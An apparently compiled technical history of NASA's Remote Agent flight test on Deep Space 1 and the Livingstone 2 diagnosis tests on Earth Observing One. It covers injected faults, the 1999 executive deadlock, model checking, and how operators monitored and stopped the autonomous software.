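Two explanations remained at this stage, each requiring only one fault. The open-position sensor might have failed, or the cover might have stuck partway open. The cover could not have stuck fully closed, because the closed-position sensor was working and no longer detected it there.

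The satellite then took its picture and received the command to close the cover. The closed-position sensor read "fully closed", which would have been impossible if the cover had stuck partway. Livingstone 2 therefore ruled out a stuck cover, which left the sensor fault as the only explanation. The team had chosen this scenario to show that the program could revise its list of explanations when new evidence arrived.

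Livingstone 2 could rule out a stuck cover only because its model assumed that a stuck cover stays stuck. If the cover had jammed while opening and then closed normally, the readings would have been the same, and Livingstone 2 would have wrongly attributed them to the sensor. A sensor fault was also harder to rule out than a stuck cover, because Livingstone 2 recorded it as an "unknown fault", which was compatible with any reading.

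This scenario required the team to alter only one telemetry value, which was false only while the cover was open. The team made as few changes as possible in every fault scenario, but some faults required more than others. To imitate a cover stuck closed, for example, they had to make both position sensors indicate a closed cover while the real one was open. Altering only the open-position reading would have reproduced the sensor fault instead.

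The satellite's other imaging instrument, Hyperion, had only one cover sensor in the model. The team wrote one scenario for a cover stuck open and another for a failed cover sensor. In the ground tests, the diagnosis engine, Livingstone 2, produced the same two candidates for both scenarios, the cover and its sensor, because it had no second sensor reading to distinguish between them.

In a similar scenario, telemetry continued to report the power supply for the Advanced Land Imager's cover mechanism as "enabled" when it should have been "disabled". Either the power had failed to turn off or its sensor was wrong, and it was impossible to tell which from the later readings.

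To end an injected fault on the Earth Observing One satellite, the team had to restore the telemetry and clear the diagnosis. Otherwise, the diagnostic program, Livingstone 2, would have kept the fault from one scenario in its record during the next. In the initial tests, the satellite's planner therefore scheduled Livingstone 2 to start before each imaging sequence and stop after it.

### What counted as a correct diagnosis

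Since several explanations could fit the same readings, the Livingstone 2 team did not require a single correct answer. A test succeeded if it met two criteria:

1. The diagnosis contained the injected fault as a candidate.
2. All the other candidates were also possible, given the commands and observations.

The first criterion did not require the program to rank the injected fault highest. This was reasonable, because an unlikely fault can produce the same readings as a likely one, and a program that ranks them correctly will put the likely one first. But a successful test could still leave engineers with the wrong explanation at the top of the list.

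The second criterion prevented Livingstone 2 from passing by listing every fault in its model. It also meant that Livingstone 2 would have failed the final stage of the cover scenario if it had kept the stuck cover on its list after the "fully closed" reading. The value of this criterion depends on who decides what is possible. Livingstone 2 reports only candidates that are consistent with its model, so checking them against the same model would catch errors in the search but not in the model. Finding errors in the model requires an engineer who can judge independently how the hardware would behave.

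A list of candidate explanations could meet both criteria without being complete, provided it included the injected fault. The first test on the satellite simulated two unrelated faults, one in each imaging instrument. Either a failed component or a failed sensor could explain each fault, which made four combinations, and Livingstone 2 listed three of them. Hayden and colleagues note that the satellite's processor was too slow for the program to search for every candidate.

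The criteria also set no time limit. Meyer and colleagues measured diagnosis time separately in the X-34 test, where the correct diagnosis came an average of 20 seconds after the sensors could first have detected the fault. Most of that delay came from waiting for readings to settle. It could matter a great deal for a program that had to act on its diagnoses, though it would matter little if the program only reported them.

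## What happened in the two flight experiments

### The first run on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent team originally had three weeks for its flight test, starting on 10 May 1999. The first week went to recovering the spacecraft from the anomaly of 6 May, and the project took back the third to prepare for the asteroid encounter in July. With only the week of 17 May left, the project let the team skip the 12-hour scenario and start with the more important two-day one. Nayak and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the managers already trusted the software, although the shortage of time would explain the decision just as well.

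At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the two-day scenario had started. Deep Space 1 was then about 120 million kilometers from Earth, and a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back. Rayman (1999), chief mission engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, described the day for the public in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*.

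The planner's first task was to make a plan, and its search was unlike any the team had seen before. It ran into more dead ends and had to back up and try alternatives much more often than it had the day before, when the team ran the same scenario on a testbed called Papabed under conditions they believed were identical. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the file listing the asteroids to photograph differed between the spacecraft and the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

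Nayak and colleagues present this as a lucky demonstration that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. It also exposed a gap in the rehearsal, since the testbed had not been using the spacecraft's actual data. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort at the time resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous software.

The injected camera fault then went as rehearsed, and by 8:15 that evening the executive was carrying out a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. Overnight the spacecraft made long turns toward its target asteroids and photographed them, and it could not communicate with Earth while it did so. It then turned to its thrust heading and started the ion engine.

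### How the deadlock happened

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The spacecraft was healthy and most of the Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

The executive consisted of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor. Some threads coordinated by signaling events to each other. Each event had a counter, which went up whenever a thread signaled the event, and a thread that depended on the event kept a copy of the last count it had read. Before going to sleep, the thread compared its copy with the counter. If they differed, a new signal had arrived while the thread was busy, so it continued without waiting. If they matched, it waited for the next signal.

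The weak point was the short gap between making the comparison and starting to wait. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code with the names changed. With two threads, A and B, it could fail like this:

1. Thread A compares its copy of the counter for event 1 with the current value. They match, so A is about to wait for event 1.
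2. Before A starts waiting, the processor switches to thread B, which signals event 1. The signal raises the counter and wakes any thread that is waiting for the event, but A is not waiting yet.
3. Thread B finishes its work and waits for event 2, which only A can signal.
4. Thread A resumes and starts waiting for event 1. It does not look at the counter again, so it never learns that the event has already happened.

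From then on, A and B were each waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. The situation that led to it is called a race condition, because the result depends on which thread gets there first. The standard remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code during which other threads cannot interfere. The programmers had not put the comparison and the wait inside one, so B was able to signal the event after the comparison but before the wait.

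The error had never appeared on the ground. In the JPL press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), computer scientist Nicola Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times before the flight. Havelund and colleagues count more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight testbed. But the order in which threads run depends on the operating system and what else the processor is doing, and the testers did not control it. They could repeat a scenario many times without the operating system ever switching threads inside the gap.

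### Finding the cause

The operators first decided to leave the spacecraft alone. It was in no apparent danger, and Rayman wrote on 19 May that the team did not want to disturb anything that might help explain the problem. They then sent several commands to find out what state the software was in. Although its plan was stuck, the executive could still accept these low-level commands, which was one of its 13 validation objectives.

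Telemetry had already shown that the Remote Agent was still running, which ruled out a crash, and that the executive had neither abandoned the plan nor merely failed to send one command. A command from the ground halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's status report. A backup command, which the Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine down. By late afternoon, the team had traced the problem to the missing critical section.

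JPL's press release gives the software much of the credit for finding the cause, quoting Muscettola as saying that the Remote Agent had helped by "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". According to the technical reports, however, people worked out the cause from telemetry and from the replies to their commands. The diagnosis engine looked for faults in the spacecraft's devices, but the fault on 18 May was in the executive.

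### A new scenario without the patch

The first run had met an estimated 70 percent of the objectives, or about nine of the 13. To cover the rest, the team created a six-hour scenario with ion thrusting, three injected faults and two plans made back to back. One of the faults, a failed sensor, came from the 12-hour scenario that never flew. The team also wrote a patch for the deadlock. Designing the new scenario and testing it with the patch on Papabed took about 10 hours overnight. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of the software's development at NASA's Ames Research Center, said in JPL's press release that without on-board planning the ground team would have needed days to prepare a new plan.

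On Wednesday the project accepted the new scenario but rejected the patch, because the team had not tested it enough. The Remote Agent team had been cautious about late changes all year. Since January, a board of its senior members had reviewed every proposed change to the code. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests overall and 6 of the last 10. Each fix altered a program that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to leave a known error in place and design the scenario to avoid it.

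The team could not avoid the deadlock in the same way, because it depended on timing and could in principle occur in any scenario. The project instead relied on a judgment, based on experience with the ground testbeds, that it was very unlikely to recur within six hours. Those testbeds had not revealed the deadlock before it first occurred, so the team prepared and tested a contingency procedure that would still achieve most of the remaining objectives if the executive got stuck again.

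The faulty code was still on board, unchanged, when the Remote Agent took control again on Friday. Popular accounts often tell this differently. *Very Remote Debugging* says that the team fixed the running code while the spacecraft was in deep space, and it quotes a programmer who says that being able to type Lisp expressions to the spacecraft and see the results was invaluable "in finding and fixing the problem". The reports that the team wrote in 1999 and 2000 support only the claim that it found the problem.

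### The second run and the lost monitor value

The six-hour scenario started on the morning of Friday 21 May. Rayman reported two days later that the Remote Agent had handled all three injected faults by reactivating the electronics unit, attributing the false reading to the sensor and working around the stuck thruster.

The run also contained a real fault. To start the ion engine, the Remote Agent sent the preparatory commands and waited for confirmation of each. The engine carried out one of these commands, but the monitor value that should have confirmed it was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX Manager, the program that passed messages to the Remote Agent. Without the confirmation, the executive stopped the start-up sequence, as its procedure required, and went on with the rest of the plan. The spacecraft did no ion thrusting that day, but this did not prevent the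 team from meeting any of its objectives because the Remote Agent had already started the engine on Tuesday.

The lost value would have shown that a command had worked. Without it, the Remote Agent had an incorrect record of the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues call the discrepancy benign, and in this case it was, because the executive responded by doing less. Losing a message that the engine had started thrusting might have been more serious, because the planner relied on information about when the engine was on to decide when the camera could take pictures.

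The team had known about this weakness before the flight. If each monitor had repeated its current value at regular intervals, the next message would have made up for the lost one, but the team had decided that this was outside the scope of the experiment. Telemetry quickly showed that a monitor message had gone missing, but not whether the flight software had failed to send it or the Remote Agent had failed to receive it. Nayak and colleagues reported that the investigation was still open on 28 May, and Bernard and colleagues had no explanation in February 2000.

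The two runs together met all 13 objectives, and every account of the experiment reports the result as 100 percent. This figure means that the team saw each listed capability work. It doesn't reflect the deadlock or the lost value, because no objective required a run to reach its planned end or the software to detect a missing message.

### How long the Remote Agent was in control

Published figures for the length of the experiment range from 20 hours to several days, mostly because they measure different things. JPL's first-day press release, *computer program assumes spacecraft command*, announced a 48-hour test. The first run lasted 29 hours, from 11 a.m. on Monday until the halt command at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday. Adding the six hours on Friday gives the 35-hour total implied by JPL's figures.

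Hayden and colleagues, who later flew Livingstone 2, credit the earlier version with 20 hours. That is the time from the start of the run to 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the team noticed that the plan had stopped. The deadlock happened at some earlier point, during the thrusting, so the Remote Agent carried out plans for less than 26 hours in all. It was switched on but stuck for about the last nine hours of the first run. The phrase "several days" in Bernard and colleagues' report fits only the whole period from 17 to 21 May.

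### Formal analysis before and after the flight

Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues at Ames had found an error of the same kind in another part of the executive. Between April and May 1997, they examined some of the executive's core services with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and tries every order in which its threads could take turns, not just those that happen to occur in ordinary tests. It reports any order that breaks a stated rule.

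The group examined the part of the software that handled conditions tasks needed, such as the camera being on. A task locked each condition it needed so no other task could change it. A separate thread, the daemon, compared the locked conditions with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupted any task whose condition had failed. The group checked two rules: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must end.

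The group found five errors using SPIN. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the last made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. In one of the errors, the daemon checked its event counters, found nothing new and went to sleep. If a condition failed just after the check, the daemon missed the signal and left the affected tasks running. This is the first half of the deadlock on Deep Space 1. The group recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section, which the flight code turned out to lack.

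Each search through every order took the computer at most 20 seconds, but the group had first spent about 12 person-weeks turning roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model that SPIN could handle. They simplified it informally, without proving that the model preserved every error in the code, though every error they found in the model was also in the real code.

The group gives two reasons why this work did not prevent the deadlock. The work was meant to evaluate the method, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. The code that failed in flight was also written after the analysis had ended, so the analysis could not have caught the error. But the developers had acknowledged the earlier errors in 1997, and someone who kept those in mind while reading the new code might have recognized the problem.

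After the flight, on Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error. The group gave itself until Monday. Some members read through the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to the others on Saturday without pointing out the suspected error. By Sunday morning, the others had modeled the code in Java and used a translator called Java PathFinder to convert the model into the language of the SPIN model checker. SPIN reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

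The exercise was only partly blind, because the group already knew that the failure involved an exchange of messages between two processes, and members of both teams noticed the resemblance to the error from 1997. People found the suspicious code by reading it, and the model checker then proved that it could fail. They had so little code to model that simplifying it took about two hours. The result is good evidence that a model checker can settle a specific suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error in the entire executive without any hints.

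Ron Garret, who worked on the executive, remembers more formal assurance than these documents describe. In *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive podcast interview, he recalls long ground tests and a formal proof that the executive's programming language prevented such problems. He says the team was "very confident that it was going to work and it didn't work". According to Havelund and colleagues, the Remote Agent's qualification for flight relied on conventional testing, and the formal work was a feasibility study. Even if the language had been proved safe, programmers could still have worked around its protections. The faulty code reads an event's counter using a Lisp notation that gives access to a package's internal names, so it may have bypassed the protection Garret describes.

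Bernard and colleagues had chosen most tests to check the models of the spacecraft, and had assumed that these tests would also exercise the general-purpose programs underneath. They concluded that this was reasonable for code that had been in use for years but riskier for newer code, such as the part of the executive that ran plans, where the deadlock occurred.

### Seventeen scenarios on Earth Observing One

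Livingstone 2's flight tests began in September 2004 with two checks that operators commanded from the ground, and it passed both. The first was the test with two simultaneous faults. The second was a dark calibration without faults, which used every command in the imaging sequence except those that open and close the covers.

The satellite's planner then scheduled the main scenarios, so the team did not have to fit them into ten-minute radio contacts. The 17 scenarios were the 15 with faults, one that took a normal picture, and one that took two normal pictures in succession. Hayden and colleagues reported in 2004 that the first eight had succeeded, and in their final report in 2005 that 16 of the 17 had been validated.

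The results in orbit sometimes differed from those on the ground. When the team simulated the Advanced Land Imager's cover being stuck closed, Livingstone 2 ranked the stuck cover as the most likely explanation both on the ground and in orbit. Its less likely alternative was a combination of two faults, but the combination was different in orbit. The two combinations were equally likely, and the shortened search in orbit found only one of them. Both diagnoses were correct by the team's criteria.

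Hayden and colleagues contrast the 17 Earth Observing One scenarios with only two for the Remote Agent. This exaggerates the difference, because the Remote Agent's two scenarios contained four injected faults, while most of the Earth Observing One scenarios had one each. It is fairer to compare the total number of faults, which was 15 for Earth Observing One and four for the Remote Agent.

### The fault that left no trace

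FS01, the scenario that Livingstone 2 failed on the ground, involved the data gate of the Advanced Land Imager, which has to be enabled for the instrument to take a picture. In the scenario, the gate stayed disabled when the software commanded it to open. A real fault of this kind would prevent the satellite from taking the image.

Hayden and colleagues first ran the scenario with the diagnosis engine, Livingstone 2, on its own, and it correctly reported that the gate had failed. On the testbed with flight hardware, it reported nothing. The imaging sequence enabled the gate and disabled it again before any telemetry could arrive to show that it had been enabled. When a reading did arrive, it was "disabled", which was the correct state by then, so no reading contradicted Livingstone 2's model.

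The delay came from the system around Livingstone 2. Telemetry from the instrument arrived only every four seconds, and the overloaded processor often handled it late, so the team had to set waiting periods of 8 to 40 seconds after commands. The engine could miss a state that was shorter than the waiting period. In the earlier test, the engine had received its commands and readings from a prepared file, and the readings always came in time.

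What happened to FS01 in orbit is less certain. In 2004 the team expected the scenario to fail there too if the delays were similar. The final report lists 17 scenarios as tested and 16 as validated, and discusses a missed diagnosis for FS01. The simplest interpretation is that the team ran FS01 in orbit and Livingstone 2 missed the fault again. But "tested" could include the ground runs, in which case the team might have left FS01 out of the flight program. Either way, the engine and its model could diagnose this fault, but the installed system could not do so at the speed of a normal imaging sequence.

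### At least 143 days of monitoring

After the scenarios, the team left Livingstone 2 running for longer periods while the satellite did its normal work. The five runs add up to 143 days.

| Start of run | Length | False alarms | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 22 days | Yes | None reported |
| January 2005 | 49 hours | None | None reported |
| April 2005 | 23 days | None | A software error halted the satellite's autonomy software |
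| May 2005 | 41 days | None | None reported |
| July 2005 | 55 days | Yes, at the end | The team stopped the software for an orbital maneuver |

The satellite took about 15 pictures a day, or roughly 2,100 imaging sequences over the five runs. No real fault occurred in the parts that Livingstone 2 monitored.

From the second run onward, the team used a new version of the software that covered seven more activities, including calibrations using the Sun and the Moon. Some of these used command sequences stored on the satellite. Livingstone 2 had no access to the individual commands in them, so the executive, SCL, had to break the sequences down and pass the commands on. The team otherwise kept changes to the model to a minimum, partly to avoid "blemishing the good record" they had built up. This was sensible for a small project, but keeping the model small also left fewer ways for it to be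 wrong.

The April run ended when the planner, CASPER, was interrupted by the removal of a file it was processing. The satellite's recorder, whose processor ran all the autonomous software, needed a cold start. Livingstone 2 had no model of the planner, so this real fault was outside its scope.

The first false alarm occurred when the satellite began taking a picture before a high-speed radio contact had finished. During these contacts, the recorder plays its images back to Earth. The version of Livingstone 2 in use in December 2004 did not receive the playback commands, so the software normally withheld the resulting telemetry from it. But Livingstone 2 had to be on for the picture, so it detected the recorder changing state without a corresponding command and diagnosed a failure. The team had known about this limitation, and the next version received the playback commands.

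The second false alarm occurred in September 2005, at the end of the 55-day run. The log shows that Livingstone 2 received a reading that power to the imager's cover mechanism was on about 0.3 seconds before it received the report of the command that had turned it on, so the power appeared to have come on without a command. The report arrived late because the processor was at 100 percent load and SCL gave incoming telemetry a higher priority than the script that reported commands.

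The engine's waiting periods guarded against late readings, but this one came early. Hayden and colleagues stress that Livingstone 2 reasoned correctly from the information it received. That is true of both false alarms, but an operator would still have seen a fault report about healthy hardware. Their report concludes that the 55-day run had no false alarms, but its table and log extract contradict this.

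### Injected faults beside unplanned failures

On both spacecraft, the injected faults imitated broken devices and sensors. The unplanned failures all arose in software or in messages between programs, and most involved timing.

| Flight | Injected faults and outcomes | Unplanned failures and causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1, 17–18 May 1999 | Camera switch stuck on: after several attempts to turn the camera off, the planner made a new plan that left it on | Deadlock in the executive: no critical section around a check and the wait that followed it |
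| Deep Space 1, 21 May 1999 | Electronics unit not responding: reactivated<br>Wrong sensor reading: sensor identified as the cause<br>Thruster stuck closed: switched to another control mode | Monitor value lost on its way to the Remote Agent: cause still unknown in February 2000 |
| Earth Observing One, scenarios from September 2004 | 15 fault modes: 14 diagnosed; FS01 missed on the ground, with its result in orbit uncertain | None reported |
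| Earth Observing One, long runs from December 2004 to September 2005 | None: the runs monitored normal operations | False alarm: recorder telemetry arrived without the matching commands<br>Halt of the autonomy software: removal of a file the planner was processing<br>False alarm: an overloaded processor delivered a reading before its command |

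## How ground operators watch and override the software

In both experiments, the software was supposed to handle the injected faults without human help. Some of the unplanned failures did require help, which operators could provide only because the teams had prepared ways to see what the software was doing and to stop it.

### What operators needed before handing over control

Operators who normally wrote every timed command now had to let the Remote Agent choose the commands. In return, they needed a way to command the spacecraft directly, the authority to switch it back to a less autonomous mode, a way to introduce autonomy in steps, and some idea of what the software would do next.

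The designers met the first three needs by letting the ground team decide how much of the work to hand over. Bernard and colleagues define six levels:

| Level | Ground team | Planner | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends commands in real time | Not used | Not used |
| 2 | Writes a sequence of commands | Not used | Carries out the sequence |
| 3 | Writes a plan and sends it to the executive | Not used | Carries out the plan |
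| 4 | Writes a plan and sends it to the planner as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Carries out the plan |
| 5 | Writes a plan but leaves some goals for the planner to work out | Completes the plan | Carries out the plan |
| 6 | Sets the goals | Makes the plan | Carries out the plan |

At level 1, commands bypassed the Remote Agent, and at level 2 the executive worked much like the program that runs timed commands on an ordinary spacecraft. Operators could also mix the levels. They could put a file of low-level commands into a plan as a single activity, which the planner would schedule without modeling its contents. Or they could add a specific activity to the list of goals, and the planner would check it against its model and add whatever else the activity required, such as a turn beforehand.

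The diagnosis engine received copies only of the commands that the executive sent. If operators had switched a device on with a direct command, the engine would probably have diagnosed the change as a fault, unless they had also sent the command that corrected the engine's record.

The team planned to introduce autonomy in steps, starting at level 3 with the 12-hour scenario and moving to level 6 later. The anomaly in early May used up the time for that, so the Remote Agent started its first run in space at level 6. The project went through the lower levels only on the ground.

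Operators' need to predict the software's behavior was the hardest to meet. Bernard and colleagues argue that operators could predict the Remote Agent's behavior within limits, just as they can with attitude control and fault protection, which also choose commands based on current readings. The comparison is fair in principle, but those programs choose from a much narrower range of actions. In the same report, Bernard and colleagues concede that no method existed for describing what the Remote Agent would do in novel situations, so the team had difficulty specifying the exact limits of its correct behavior.

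Operators also depended on specialists to write the goals, which Bernard and colleagues call a "black art" that only one or two team members had mastered. Operators could therefore stop the software themselves, but would have needed one of these specialists to redirect it.

### Who acts first when something breaks

On Deep Space 1, the Remote Agent had a chance to deal with a fault before fault protection did. The team arranged this by setting the Remote Agent's response threshold slightly below that of fault protection. If the Remote Agent did not resolve the fault before the higher threshold was reached, fault protection would shut down the Remote Agent and deal with the fault itself.

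Suppose, for illustration, that the Remote Agent responds when the spacecraft points 1 degree away from its target, conventional fault protection responds at 2 degrees, and a fault makes the error grow by 0.1 degrees a minute. The Remote Agent then has 10 minutes to find the cause and correct it before fault protection responds. If the error grows by 1 degree a minute, it has one minute. Engineers can allow more time by widening the gap between the thresholds, but lowering the first makes false alarms more likely, and raising the second lets a real fault go further before fault protection responds.

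Shutting down the Remote Agent before dealing with the fault is sensible, because two programs commanding the same device could undo each other's work. The designers also had to keep fault protection from interrupting a recovery that was going well, so the ordinary flight software did not count the executive's standby state as a fault. This let the planner spend about an hour making a new plan without triggering fault protection.

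The injected faults barely tested this handover in flight, if at all. The false reading from the camera switch lasted for the whole first run, and the Remote Agent could not clear it, yet fault protection never ended the experiment. Either fault protection had no rule about that switch or the false reading did not reach it. A proper test of the handover would need a fault that both programs can detect and that the Remote Agent fails to fix in time.

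Thresholds on sensor readings also do not protect against software that stops working. When the executive deadlocked on 18 May, the spacecraft was healthy, so fault protection had nothing to respond to.

The Remote Agent could also request its own shutdown. Its diagnosis engine modeled some switches and bus devices that the Remote Agent did not control, and it could request an abort if one of these was in a state outside the scope of the experiment. This safeguard is useful for software with a limited model, but it works only for the kinds of problems that the engineers thought to include.

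### The single stop command

A single command, from the ground or from fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent completely. Nayak and colleagues call this a "safety net". The team reasoned that the software could then endanger the spacecraft in only two ways: by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing improper commands.

To test the first danger, they had the Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up those resources on the ground testbeds that most resembled the spacecraft. The Remote Agent also ran at a very low priority, just below the program that issued ordinary timed commands, which could therefore use the processor first.

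To guard against improper commands, engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed records of the normal scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. The human review was the weaker safeguard because it covered normal runs, while the main worry was that the Remote Agent would put together untested sequences after something had gone wrong. The stop command could not make up for this weakness, because it would prevent further commands but could not undo one that had already opened a valve or started a turn.

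The RAX Manager, which relayed the Remote Agent's messages, shut the agent down by first cutting off its communication with the flight software and then stopping its task. The RAX-STOP message ended the experiment cleanly in normal circumstances, while RAX-ABORT killed the program if the manager detected an abnormality.

The manager cut the connection before shutting down the Remote Agent, so the Remote Agent could not send any more commands even if it was malfunctioning or slow to shut down. The manager was also part of the conventional flight software, so the shutdown did not depend on the Remote Agent working correctly. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control helped convince the project team that ground controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

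### What a stop command leaves behind

The manager's two steps ended a program, but they did not switch off a camera, turn the antenna toward Earth or shut down the ion engine. On 18 May the backup command stopped the engine. Scheduling the end of a risky activity before it begins is a good precaution because it works even if the software that started the activity has failed.

If fault protection ends the experiment, it also returns the spacecraft to a known state as part of its response to the fault. If operators end the experiment, they have to do this themselves by working out from telemetry what each device is doing and then commanding the changes they want. They cannot assume the autonomous software's last record of the spacecraft is correct, because an error in that record may be why they ended the experiment.

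Before operators could start or restart the Remote Agent, they had to put the spacecraft, its file system and its memory into the state the software needed. Each start unpacked a fresh copy of the program into memory.

Stopping Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One was much simpler, because the program sent no commands. Hayden and colleagues describe ground procedures for starting and stopping its four tasks, changing how long it waited for readings after a command, and fetching and deleting its log files. Another procedure reset a counter that kept the logs from filling the available memory between ground contacts by limiting how many test scenarios could run.

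Operators could also use these procedures to send up a new diagnostic model, but changing the program's code meant resending the entire autonomy software package, which took several days. They could switch off a faulty diagnosis engine during a single radio contact, but repairing it took longer.

### What operators could see

The Remote Agent sent telemetry at an average of 10 bits per second, or about 4,500 bytes an hour, which is roughly two pages of plain text. To stay within that rate, the software reported events instead of repeatedly sending its whole state. These events included progress through the plan, changes of diagnosis, and messages between its programs.

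Deep Space 1's normal telemetry also included a heartbeat from each of the Remote Agent's main programs, a regular signal meant to show that the program was still running. A missing heartbeat is good evidence that a program has crashed, but a continuing one is much weaker evidence that the program is working properly, because it can keep sending the signal after it has stopped making progress. When the executive deadlocked, for example, it still appeared to be running.

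The team built several displays for this information:

- **PacketView** listed each message as a line of colored text. It used the messages' serial numbers to detect gaps, and marked each missing message in a color of its own. It also showed how long ago the last message had arrived.
- **ExecView** showed the plan as a set of timelines, with each activity marked as future, in progress, completed or overdue. When an activity ran late, ExecView worked out the effect on later ones.
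- **Stanley**, the program that engineers also used to build diagnostic models, showed a diagram of the spacecraft. Working parts were blue if off and green if on, and faulty ones were yellow, purple or red, depending on how serious the fault was.

Stanley relied on a second copy of the diagnosis engine, which ran on the ground. The spacecraft sent down only the independent variables in the engine's model, and the ground copy worked out the rest, which saved a lot of radio capacity. This let operators see what the onboard engine had concluded, but not independently check it, because both copies used the same model and the ground copy would have repeated any error in it.

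Reporting only changes had a serious disadvantage: the meaning of one message could depend on an earlier one. If the message that an activity had finished was lost, for example, a display could keep treating that activity as unfinished and miscalculate everything that depended on it. The team had designed ExecView for debugging the executive on the ground, and it could not handle missing messages. During the flight, it gave its users some false conclusions about how far the plan had progressed.

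PacketView was harder to read, but it made gaps in the data visible. Bernard and colleagues concluded that, because the team had developed most of the tools late, only those that presented the data most obviously were of high value. They recommend designing telemetry early and using it as the main way to debug the software on the ground, so that engineers find out before the flight whether the telemetry is sufficient.

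The public displays had a similar problem. The team emailed plain-English summaries to about 2,000 subscribers and put the spacecraft's timelines on a website. Because of time pressure, the team designed these tools only for expected events, including the injected faults, so the tools did not accurately reflect the software problems that occurred.

Operators also needed to know what should happen next, so the team gave them a predicted-events file, which listed the high-level actions in the plan and the low-level commands that the Remote Agent would issue. Mission control needed it to know when to have the specialist for each part of the spacecraft at their desk. Such a file also lets people notice when an expected event, such as the end of the thrusting on 18 May, does not happen.

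### The planner's unexpected search

Of the Remote Agent's three main programs, the spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner. To build their confidence, the Remote Agent team ran an identical planner on the ground. It received telemetry from the spacecraft and used the Papabed testbed for the other software and files it needed. Operators could run it to see roughly how the onboard planner would behave.

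Ground operators could follow the planner's search on a display called PS Graph, which plotted the number of steps taken on the horizontal axis and the depth of the search on the vertical axis. While each choice led directly to the next, the line rose at 45 degrees. When the planner hit a dead end and went back to try something else, the line fell below that diagonal. If the line kept returning to the same depth for a large number of steps, the planner was probably stuck trying fruitless alternatives and unlikely to finish within its time limit.

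This display showed the planner's unexpected search on 17 May. The line from the spacecraft bent away from the diagonal much more than the line from the rehearsal on Papabed. The team had particular reason for alarm because most of the new planner problems they had found in the months before the flight were cases where the planner worked correctly but searched too long to produce a plan in time.

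A simple plot showed people that the flight differed from the rehearsal, even though none of the commands or device readings looked wrong. To find the cause, a mismatched asteroid file, they had to compare the inputs, which they could have done before the flight.

The episode also shows how hard it is to set a rule for stopping autonomous software. The bent line was unexpected but harmless, and stopping the software at every unexpected sign would have ended the experiment in its first hours. Yet the plot would have been useless if operators had ignored such signs. With PS Graph, they could at least wait to see whether the planner would make progress before its time limit.

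Bernard and colleagues are more optimistic. The planner had never received this combination of pictures before, but the team had tested how it planned each kind, and they argue that people can build confidence in complex behavior from confidence in its parts. But testing each part separately would not have exposed some of the planner's worst difficulties before the flight, which came from combinations such as an awkward match between the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time of the next pictures.

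### Two rehearsals

The team also practiced the operators' work in two operational readiness tests, which Nayak and colleagues describe as a dress rehearsal of the procedures and contingencies. The Remote Agent ran on Hotbench, a ground testbed with a flight computer and some spare flight hardware, and its telemetry went to workstations in the mission control center.

The first test covered the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario, mainly to practice the start-up procedure, including setting up the file system and memory. The second covered the entire two-day scenario. The operations team watched the key events and took breaks between them, which worked well for following a long run without exhausting people. They used a similar schedule during the flight, while members of the Remote Agent team kept watch around the clock.

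The rehearsals exposed several shortcomings in the ground displays, which the team fixed before the flight. ExecView's trouble with missing messages either did not come up or was not fixed. A testbed connected to mission control by cable may well deliver every message, and then a rehearsal will not expose this kind of weakness unless someone deliberately removes a few. Testers who inject faults into a spacecraft's readings could also inject them into its telemetry to see how operators interpret it.

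### Delay and loss of contact

Even an alert operator cannot stop the software immediately. Evidence of a wrong response has to travel to Earth, somebody has to recognize it and decide what to do, and the stop command has to travel back. For Deep Space 1 on 17 May, the round trip alone took more than 13 minutes. For a spacecraft at Mars, it can take up to 44 minutes. Only software on board can prevent damage that happens before a stop command can arrive.

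Deep Space 1 was also out of contact for long periods by design. During the experiment, it could point its main antenna at Earth or its camera at an asteroid, but not both, so the team could not communicate with it while it took navigation pictures. It kept the antenna on Earth while the ion engine was running, so telemetry was available when the executive deadlocked. If the executive had stopped while the spacecraft was taking pictures, no plan would have turned the antenna back toward Earth, and operators would probably have had to rely on fault protection or some other program to do it.

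Earth Observing One had almost no signal delay, but with 10-minute contacts about three hours apart, operators could reach it only about 5 percent of the time. If its software did something wrong just after a contact ended, they would find out about three hours later. If they then took more than 10 minutes to understand the problem, they would have to wait for the next contact to send a command, more than six hours after the error. At its usual rate of 15 pictures a day, the satellite would have taken about four more pictures by then. Operators could shorten the wait by using NASA's network of relay satellites, which could carry commands and low-rate telemetry.

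Livingstone 2 sent a heartbeat signal to the ground along with its diagnoses. Reading them a few hours late did no harm, because the program could not act on a mistaken diagnosis. A diagnosis engine that commanded repairs would have needed a different arrangement, since operators would have learned of a bad repair only after it was over.

### Override rules for crewed spacecraft

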